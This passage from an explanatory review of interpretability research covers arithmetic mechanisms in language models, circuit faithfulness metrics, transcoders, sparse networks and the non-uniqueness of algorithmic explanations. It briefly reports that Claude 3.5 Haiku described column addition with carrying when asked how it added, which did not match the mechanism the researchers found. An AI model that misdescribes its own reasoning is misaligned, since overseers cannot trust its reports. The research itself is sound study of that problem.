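A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of the numbers. But on three of five other tasks, including division by 5, the directions of greatest variation did better than the helix. GPT-J's activations therefore seem to hold information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

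### How GPT-J builds the answer

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the step that processes each token separately. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The outputs of the earlier MLPs fit the a + b helix increasingly well and affect the answer mainly through later layers, while the later MLPs affect the scores more directly.

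At some layers, patching in a nine-quantity helix for a + b restored the answer better than patching in the 27 directions in which the last token's activations vary most. However, the researchers calculated the helix from the correct sum, whereas they derived the 27 directions from the activations alone. The result shows that the last token encodes the sum as a helix, but not how the model obtained the sum. A model that looked up each sum in a table and stored it as a helix would pass the same test.

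Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric formulas that Nanda and colleagues proposed for small networks, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate that calculation. The pizza method would also end with the sum on a circle, so their evidence does not fully support their title.

The analysis of individual neurons was more successful. GPT-J could complete 80% of the test prompts using only about 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, when the others were replaced with their averages. Replacing the input to each of these important neurons with a formula made of periodic and linear terms in a, b and a + b preserved about 75% of the performance they gave with their real inputs.

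They also found the a + b helix in the other two models, but it had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They think Llama may use additional methods, because its MLPs, unlike GPT-J's, multiply pairs of values.

The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. For 47 + 85, these mistakes would be 122 and 142. Answers like 122 don't seem to come from forgetting to carry, because that mistake should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They suggest the mistakes come from the model's final scores for possible answers, which often rise and fall every ten numbers, so 122 and 142 score close to 132. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why 122 is the more common mistake.

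### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They described the computation in terms of features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. The features came from a substitute they had trained to approximate the outputs of the model's MLPs. Since the substitute might work differently from the model, they also checked their conclusions by intervening on the model itself.

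They found two parallel paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had memorized a table of one-digit sums. If the first path narrows the answer to the range 88 to 97, for example, the second leaves only 95.

The tens digit comes from the rough estimate of the whole sum, which already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9, so neither path carries the one.

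When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described column addition, including the carry. The same features were active when it gave the answer in this conversation, so its explanation did not match the mechanism they had found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The method Claude described is correct, but that is not evidence that the model used it.

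The model also uses the feature for 6 + 9 outside sums written with a plus sign. The feature was active when the model had to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Neurons that follow local rules also work across different kinds of prompt. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. They found a set of important neurons common to all three formats, and these neurons mostly followed the same kinds of rule in each. When a model failed in one format but succeeded in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than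 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activations came from late in the network and may already have contained the answer.

### Longer numbers and carrying

These studies mostly used numbers short enough for the models to process as single tokens. Even among these numbers, GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, process each digit as a separate token, so they also need a way to combine digits.

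Carrying may matter more with longer numbers. *Close enough?* reports that Wen and others found that wrong answers to sums of around ten digits tend to be off by one. They attribute this to noise that pushes an internal signal for the carry over the boundary between two digits. GPT-J's mistakes on two-digit sums, which are usually off by ten, need a different explanation.

Training can also produce an explicit carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers and writes a space before each digit of the answer. The model encodes the carry at these spaces, with each carry value at a different point around a ring. The paper suggests that large pretrained models may lack such a mechanism because their training data never required systematic carrying.

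*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives another reason to expect variety. When models learn addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether waves appear in their activations. If each number is a single token, models can use several strategies, and their representations depend on the training procedure. Waves are common in language models' representations of numbers, but two models with similar waves may differ in how they organize the information.

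The large models in the detailed studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests required them to answer immediately, without writing out their working. A model that writes out its working can carry digits in the text, regardless of what happens inside a single forward pass.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence that rules and circles can belong to one mechanism. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months on a circle, so the model might move six steps around a circle of 12. Alternatively, it might calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

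A model could calculate a month by moving around a circle of 12, or by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum to a month. Both methods give the same answers. Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues located the result of the month calculation in layer 18 and copied it into the model's run on an ordinary sum. If the model had moved around a circle of 12, the copied result would not have distinguished 2 from 14. Instead, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. It therefore seems to add first and convert afterwards.

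This also helps locate some of the model's mistakes. In 63% of the month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the result into a sum revealed the right total (30 in this example). In those cases, the model added correctly but converted the total to the wrong month.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that perform addition. They selected the 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP (0.2% of the total) whose output weights pointed most strongly towards the directions that encode the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest of the layer's MLP to zero gave an accuracy of 86%. This shows that most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from these 28 neurons, but the other layers were still running normally.

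The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls in a wave that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and the neuron's output changes the position on the circle with the same period. The researchers did not use these periods to choose the neurons, so the match is not a product of that choice.

Such neurons can work together to represent a remainder that none of them represents alone. On a circle of 5, for example, remainders of 1, 2 and 3 are at 72°, 144° and 216°. If one neuron pushed towards 72° and another pushed equally hard towards 216°, their combined push would point to 144°, which represents a remainder of 2. In Llama, six neurons combine in a similar way on the circle of 5.

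The circle of 2 needs only two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues removed both, some of the probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity. Each neuron is part of the circle and also follows a local rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues described.

The study also suggests how a model might multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show in GPT-J. Every neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values. On questions about the time, 17 of the 28 neurons take one value mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. These neurons could compute the products that the trigonometric formulas require. But on ordinary sums, both values depend on both numbers, so it is unclear whether Llama uses those formulas there.

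### Comparing the accounts

| Account | Models | Unit | How much it explains | Mistakes it leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, from Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Directions in activation space | Wave formulas keep about 75% of the important neurons' performance in GPT-J | Answers 10 too high or too low |
| Two paths, from Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features of a substitute model | No overall figure for addition | A wrong rough size with the right last digit, or the reverse |
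| Local rules, from Nikankin and colleagues | Two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Neurons | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama 3 8B, on sums it gets right | Wrong answers where the rules give the right one weak support |
| Shared addition neurons, from Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons grouped by circle | 86% accuracy with 28 neurons in one MLP, against 95% normally | Nearby answers if the odd-even neurons fail |

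The figures can't be ranked against each other because each compares something different. The mistakes don't clearly distinguish between the accounts either. GPT-J's errors of 10 fit the helix, but they would also occur if one path got the rough size slightly wrong and another got the last digit right. Anthropic's researchers think their two paths resemble the helix method, with slow waves giving the rough size and fast waves the last digit.

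### What would refute the reconciliation?

If the two accounts describe one mechanism, the rules should be parts the model uses to build and read the circles. This works well for odd and even numbers and for last digits. On this view, a few periods also generate many of the rules, which gives them a short description that a bag of heuristics usually lacks.

Ranges are harder to explain. A wave with a period of 100 is positive for about 50 numbers in a row, so it can look like a range detector when all the answers are below 100. But a neuron that followed only this wave and responded to answers from 150 to 180 would also respond to those from 50 to 80. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, so this could be tested with their data. If many such neurons respond to only one of these ranges, the model must combine the circles with the line or with slower waves, or detect ranges in some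 other way.

Other rules have no obvious place on the helix. One rule in the Llama model picks out answers divisible by 8, but none of the helix's circles repeats every 8 numbers. Anthropic's researchers found features for numbers that begin with 95, and waves do not describe such features well. When only the 28 neurons were left in layer 18, the sums Llama got wrong mostly involved two large numbers, which suggests that the account is missing some neurons for slower waves.

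A stronger test would remove the circles and the line from the last token's activations and leave everything else in place. If the neurons that follow local rules still worked and the model still added correctly, the rules would not depend on the helix. Researchers could also turn the circle of 10 by one step, so that an answer of 132 had the position of 133. Later neurons that respond to last digits should then support 3 instead of 2. If most of them still supported 2, they would be getting the last digit from somewhere else.

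Researchers have run these tests only in part. In GPT-J, removing the helix from the activations for the first number harmed addition about as much as removing those activations entirely. Feucht and colleagues changed the answer by moving Llama's activations around the circles, but had to make the signal ten times its normal strength. Even then, the intervention worked for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The circles affect the answer, but something else in the model can override them.

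## How closely circuits match the networks they describe

Most circuits, like the circles in Llama 3.1 8B, leave some of a model's behaviour unexplained. This may be true of any short description of a trained network, or the unexplained part may shrink as researchers' tools improve. The evidence comes mostly from faithfulness scores, which depend heavily on how researchers calculate them.

### Computing faithfulness

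The usual test is to ablate or patch everything outside the circuit and see how much of the network's behaviour survives. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", researchers normally measure the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The normalized formula is

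faithfulness = (C − B) / (M − B).

M is the whole network's logit difference, C is the circuit's, and B is the difference that remains when researchers ablate the circuit as well. If M is 4, C is 3 and B is 2, faithfulness is 1/2, or 50%. A simpler formula leaves out B and gives 3/4, or 75%. This score is higher because it includes the preference for "Mary" that the network would have without the circuit.

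Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. A circuit scores above 100% if the parts outside it pushed the network's output away from the right answer. If M and B are almost equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the result can be very large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out both problems and cites a bounded alternative that Wu and Barez proposed in 2026.

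The score also depends on whether researchers use zero ablation, mean ablation or patching. In an invented example, a unit computes ReLU(x + c − 8), where x comes from the circuit and c from a component outside it. On one prompt, x is 3 and c is 11, so the unit's value is 6. Zero ablation sets c to 0, which changes the unit's value to 0. Mean ablation replaces c with its average over many prompts, 10, which gives 5. Patching replaces c with its value on another prompt, 9, which gives 4.

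| Method | Value of c | Unit's value | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 11 | 6 | 100% |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Patching | 9 | 4 | 67% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The component supplies a steady level of about 10, which the unit needs to respond at all, plus a small variation from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation removes only the variation, and patching replaces it with another prompt's variation. Which score is right depends on whether supplying the steady level counts as part of the task.

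### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They describe it as 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarizes two of these: "name-mover" heads produce the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one, the subject of the sentence. The whole model gets about 80% of such sentences right.

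The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tested whether it was complete and free of unnecessary parts, and they acknowledged gaps in their understanding. At the time, they knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other ways. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole heads, with averages from sentences with three different names. Patching gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores. This test fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best because they had defined their circuit by its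 connections. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's, we get 2 / 2.25, or 89%. If we divide for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

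The scores for single prompts also varied widely. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably more because of division by very small numbers than because of anything in the network. Even the middle half of the scores was widely spread, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name. A score can still be objective if researchers state which test they used, but a score of 87% doesn't mean they have found 87% of the model's algorithm. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because no two of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues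 reviewed used the same method.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A circuit's score means more if we know what score to expect from an ideal circuit or from a random one. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
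- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what is left should be unrelated to the whole model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had built to run a known program, and the other four came from trained models.

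| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in programs | Reverse a sequence; find the proportion of x's in it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a repeated phrase, such as "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
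| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Complete the sentence about John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers, and the last two come from GPT-2 small. None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test, but that test measures only how often the circuit does worse than its model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.001 lower than its model would fail, although few people would care about the difference. Passing isn't conclusive either, because Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

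The indirect-object and greater-than circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. Both were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They were also larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

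Removing more connections did not always make the indirect-object circuit less faithful. Some of its heads, called negative movers, lower the right name's score, so removing a helpful connection and a harmful one can leave that score about the same. In another test, patching the circuit's connections did more damage than patching every connection in the model. Zero ablation did not produce this odd result, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

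### Replacement models and error nodes

Heads and MLPs are large and each do many things, which may explain some of the poor fit. Smaller parts, such as features, are difficult to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so a circuit that follows features through an MLP becomes either unmanageably large or muddled.

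Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by replacing the MLPs, for example when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method and calls the altered network a replacement model. A cross-layer transcoder, in which only a few features are active at a time, replaces the MLPs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The attention steps are unchanged.

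*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that an 18-layer model's most probable next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts when the substitute replaced all its MLPs. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore correct the substitute. They fix the attention proportions, and the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values from the original run. At every layer, they also add the difference between the original MLP's output and what the features supply. If an MLP's output is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the correction is 0.8.

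The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output. The corrections appear in it as error nodes, which mark places where the network did something that the features do not account for. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, calculates the direct effects of features, input tokens and error nodes, but the error nodes have no interpretation.

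The corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. If the features supplied only 1 of the 5, an error node of 4 would still make the match exact. A better measure of the explanation is how much of the influence on the answer passes through features instead of error nodes.

The exact match also holds only for the original prompt, with no features changed. If researchers change a feature, the original model might attend to different tokens, but the replacement model keeps the same attention pattern. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the tokens it did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps.

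Some of this error comes from the transcoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports preliminary evidence that larger transcoders reproduce MLP outputs better. But training them takes a lot of computation, because the number of weights in a full set grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, took about 3,844 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Even a transcoder with no error could reach the right outputs through steps that the original network does not use.

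### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach changes the network instead of the tool. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until fewer than 1% of the weights remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others.

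They compared these sparse models with ordinary, dense ones that predict text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only a circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary, a combination that Shi and colleagues did not find in GPT-2 small.

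Gao and colleagues could also make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections. This is possible in principle for any network, because a circuit that includes the whole network is perfectly faithful. But sparse models need far fewer connections than dense ones to reach the same accuracy.

This comparison is the clearest evidence that the poor fit is partly due to the networks themselves. The researchers used the same method to find circuits in both kinds of model, so a weakness in that method cannot easily explain why the circuits in dense models were 16 times larger. Two networks can predict text equally well even if one of them does particular tasks in ways that can be described much more briefly.

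For a sparse model of a given size, more zero weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger sparse models reduce this tradeoff, but training them takes much more computation than training dense models of similar ability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it remains difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has about 124 million weights.

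The models in everyday use are dense, so findings about sparse ones may not apply to them. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which are linear maps that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that a forward pass could switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. Researchers could use a bridge to test an explanation from the sparse model on the dense one, but successful switching does not by itself prove that both models compute in the same way.

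*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights. In sparse transformers, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, perhaps partly because the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

### Taking the weights apart

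If single weights in a dense model serve many purposes, the useful parts may be combinations of weights. Parameter decomposition looks for them by splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original. A small matrix shows how this can help:

```
3  1       2  2        1  -1
1  3   =   2  2   +   -1   1
```

The matrix on the left turns the input (1,1) into (4,4). The first component also gives (4,4), and the second gives (0,0). For the input (1,−1), the matrix and the second component both give (2,−2), and the first component gives (0,0). The original matrix uses all four of its weights on both inputs, but each input needs only one component.

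Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. developed weight decomposition methods in 2025 and tried them mainly on small test networks. These methods split a network's weights into components that together reproduce them, with as few components as possible in use on any one input. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses weight decomposition to search for circuits.

These methods bring the two descriptions of a network closer together. A circuit made of such components is part of the tensor description, written as a sum. Nothing is missing if we keep every component, but there is again a remainder if we drop the ones that seem unimportant for a particular input. On the input (1, 0.9), for example, the whole matrix gives (3.9, 3.7) and the first component alone gives (3.8, 3.8), so someone still has to decide whether a difference of 0.1 in each coordinate matters.

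A related method from Anthropic replaces each MLP with a mixture of simple linear operations, few of which are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of modular addition, where one such operation can be a rotation. This comes closer to describing addition by angles than a list of features would. But these operations are learned substitutes, so they can differ from the original network in the same ways a transcoder can.

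### Programs compiled into weights

The two built-in programs that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and others published in 2023. Tracr converts a program written in RASP, a small language designed around what a transformer can do, into weights that carry it out. A RASP program can apply a function to each position in a sequence separately, which becomes an MLP, or select certain positions and average their values, which becomes an attention head.

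One of the two programs calculates, at each position, the proportion of symbols so far that are x's. The first step marks every x with 1 and every other symbol with 0, so "x a x x" becomes 1, 0, 1, 1. The second step averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The compiled transformer has two layers, but it uses only the MLP of the first and the attention head of the second.

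The algorithm in these transformers is known because it existed before the weights did. Miller and colleagues used them to check three automatic methods of finding circuits. All three recovered exactly the right connections, provided that the researchers defined those connections using the same kind of ablation as the search. Current tools can therefore find an exact circuit when a very small network contains one.

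The choice of ablation method matters even in this simple case. To average over the right positions, the attention head needs each symbol's position. This information is the same for every sequence of a given length, so patching it in from another sequence of that length changes nothing, and the connection that carries it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Knowing the algorithm doesn't settle whether the circuit should include the connection, because that depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

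Tracr shows that transformer weights can implement a compact algorithm, but it gives little evidence about what training produces. Rumelhart and McClelland's objection to the compiler analogy still stands, because Tracr's weights are compiled rather than trained. Its transformers are also tiny and do one task each, so they don't need to pack several features into the same neurons. A tool that works perfectly on them may still miss an exact circuit in a language model.

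### Noise, or part of the computation?

When a circuit accounts for most of a network's behaviour on a task, the rest of the behaviour could be noise left over from training that slightly disturbs an otherwise compact algorithm. It could also be part of how the network does the task, in which case the circuit describes only part of a longer algorithm.

The small network that adds modulo 113 supports the first reading, because its predictions improved when Nanda and colleagues removed the part of its scores that the circuit doesn't explain. Work on attention also supports it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Draye and others trained existing language models further so that each head attended to only a few tokens. The models performed almost as well as before, which suggests that much of their earlier attention was unnecessary. However, the extra training changed the weights,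 so the models may have learned to do without something they used before.

An experiment with a different nonlinear step supports the second reading. Anthropic's researchers designed the step, called SoLU, to make neurons compete, so that the few most active ones would each represent one recognizable thing. Those neurons did, but the model also packed many features into the faint activity of the others, which a later rescaling step could amplify. Someone who dismissed that activity as noise because it was small would therefore miss part of the computation.

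Language models also have redundant pathways, some of which may matter only on unusual inputs or after damage to the main one. A test on typical prompts would count those pathways as remainder. In other cases, researchers later found structure that earlier accounts had missed, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did in the small networks that combine rearrangements of objects. At least some of the gaps in the earlier accounts therefore came from incomplete analysis.

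Some of the behavior a circuit fails to explain may be left over because researchers use one circuit to cover too many prompts. They usually average a component's importance over many sentences, which hides components that matter for only a few. Wu and Barez instead looked for a separate circuit for each prompt, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that these circuits can be both small and faithful, even for complicated questions. If the circuits differ greatly from prompt to prompt, the network's overall method is closer to a collection of local rules than to one compact algorithm plus noise.

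Researchers can test whether a circuit's errors are only noise or come from a missing part of the algorithm by trying to predict them from the prompt, since only a missing part should produce errors that depend on the input. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit was consistently more faithful when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second. Some of this difference may come from how they calculated the averages for ablation. If it persists under other kinds of ablation, GPT-2 small handles the order of the names partly with components outside the circuit's 26 heads.

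## Whether a network implements one algorithm or many

Even if a short description matched a network perfectly, a different description might match it just as well. Philosophers encountered this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Can a rock run a program?

One early answer was that an object runs a program if we can pair the object's states with the program's states so that the object goes through its states in the order the program requires. Hilary Putnam proposed something like this in 1967, but in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that, by this standard, every ordinary object would run every program of a simple kind. John Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him would count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the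 program.

Suppose a traffic light's program goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock warming in the sun is at 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees at four successive moments. If we label the first and last temperatures "green", the second "amber" and the third "red", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. With other labels, the rock would have run a different program.

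Geiger and colleagues write that arguments of this kind convinced many people that they needed a stricter standard, and they find the reply by the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) compelling. Chalmers required the match to hold for what would have happened as well as what did happen. If a pedestrian can turn the light amber early by pressing a button, we must be able to do something to the rock that has the matching effect. He also required a program with several variables to match the object part by part, with the right causal relations between the parts.

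Causal abstraction meets both conditions because it uses interventions and separate groups of variables. But it also allows an alignment map, which translates the activations into new variables, so the old problem can arise again.

### Any algorithm, with the right map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on alignment maps, any algorithm matches any network under five assumptions:

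- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all possible texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, each possible answer can be reached by some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

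The match doesn't cover every possible intervention. It covers patching, in which the new values come from runs on other inputs.

The proof shows how to build the map. Suppose inputs a and b produce different activations in some layer, and the map gives these activations the codes (1,1) and (2,2). The first number stands for a variable in the algorithm, and the second is spare. If we patch the variable from b into the run on a, we get (2,1), a code that no input produces. The map has to translate (2,1) back into activations, but the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which ones. From this code we can tell that the original input was a and the new value came from b, so we can work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give it. For a rival algorithm that gives the opposite answer, we would choose different activations.

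There are always enough codes and activations for this, because units can take any real value and there are far more real numbers than inputs. The proof repeats the procedure layer by layer. The resulting map contains the algorithm's answer to every patching test, so we learn nothing about how the network works from the map's success. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

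The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built network for comparing pairs, because that network breaks the second assumption. Its hidden units take the same values for (0,0,1,1) and (0,0,0,0), so no map from those units can tell the two inputs apart, as the rival method of pairing the inputs requires. Discarding information can therefore rule out some algorithms. But language models seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input different activations.

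### Experiments with powerful maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the network's individual units. The second was linear, as in ordinary distributed alignment search. The third was a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or units.

Sutter and colleagues first studied small networks that had learned the equality task, with each object represented by four numbers. With linear maps, the three equality tests fit the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the tests fit every layer almost perfectly, so that conclusion depended on the choice of map. The most powerful maps also reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% on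 untrained networks with random weights. One proposed algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They suspect that their maps were too small to find the match, because the first object still seemed to be identifiable from the activations.

They then turned to language models completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only those with 160 million or more had learned the task. With a non-linear map, models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy at every size. A random network has no method for choosing the right name, so the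 method must have been in the map.

As training progressed, less powerful maps could match the algorithm. The largest model began to complete the sentences correctly after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its match improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

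This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find the network's own algorithm, because it suggests that training puts information into a form that simple maps can use. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear representations because of these results but cannot justify this formally.

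### Must the network solve the task?

These experiments seem to conflict with the theorem. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to models that could not solve it.

The conflict disappears once we separate ordinary runs from patched ones. Exact abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree on both. If the network gets an ordinary sentence wrong, no alignment map can correct it, because without a patch the map only translates the activations into codes and back. This is why the proof needs the fifth assumption. But patching creates new codes, and the map can send them to activations that produce the right answer.

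The score of 100% must therefore cover only patched runs, since a random network would fail on ordinary ones. Geiger and colleagues are right about the theorem, but the experiments show that an algorithm can have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy without being an abstraction of the network. Researchers can catch such cases by also checking ordinary runs, but not when the network solves its task, because every algorithm for the task then matches the network's answers on those runs.

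### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Rival explanations can arise even without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) considered only individual units and groups of units, in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

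They searched from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no mistakes, and looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that the units in each could be computing. In the second, they took two ways of building "exclusive or" from simpler gates and looked for groups of units that matched the gates in every patching test.

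| What might be unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit that does the task | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | About 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm that fits the network | Both of the two they tested |
| The place of an algorithm in the network | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms together |

One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "yes", and AND if we count only values above 1.5 as "yes".

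The totals overstate the disagreement because a circuit with one unnecessary unit counts as a separate explanation. The search that started from circuits also didn't use patching to test its interpretations, but the search that started from algorithms did, and both candidates still scored 100%. Patching ruled out the rival method in the hand-built network, so it can eliminate some candidates, but it doesn't always leave only one.

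Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

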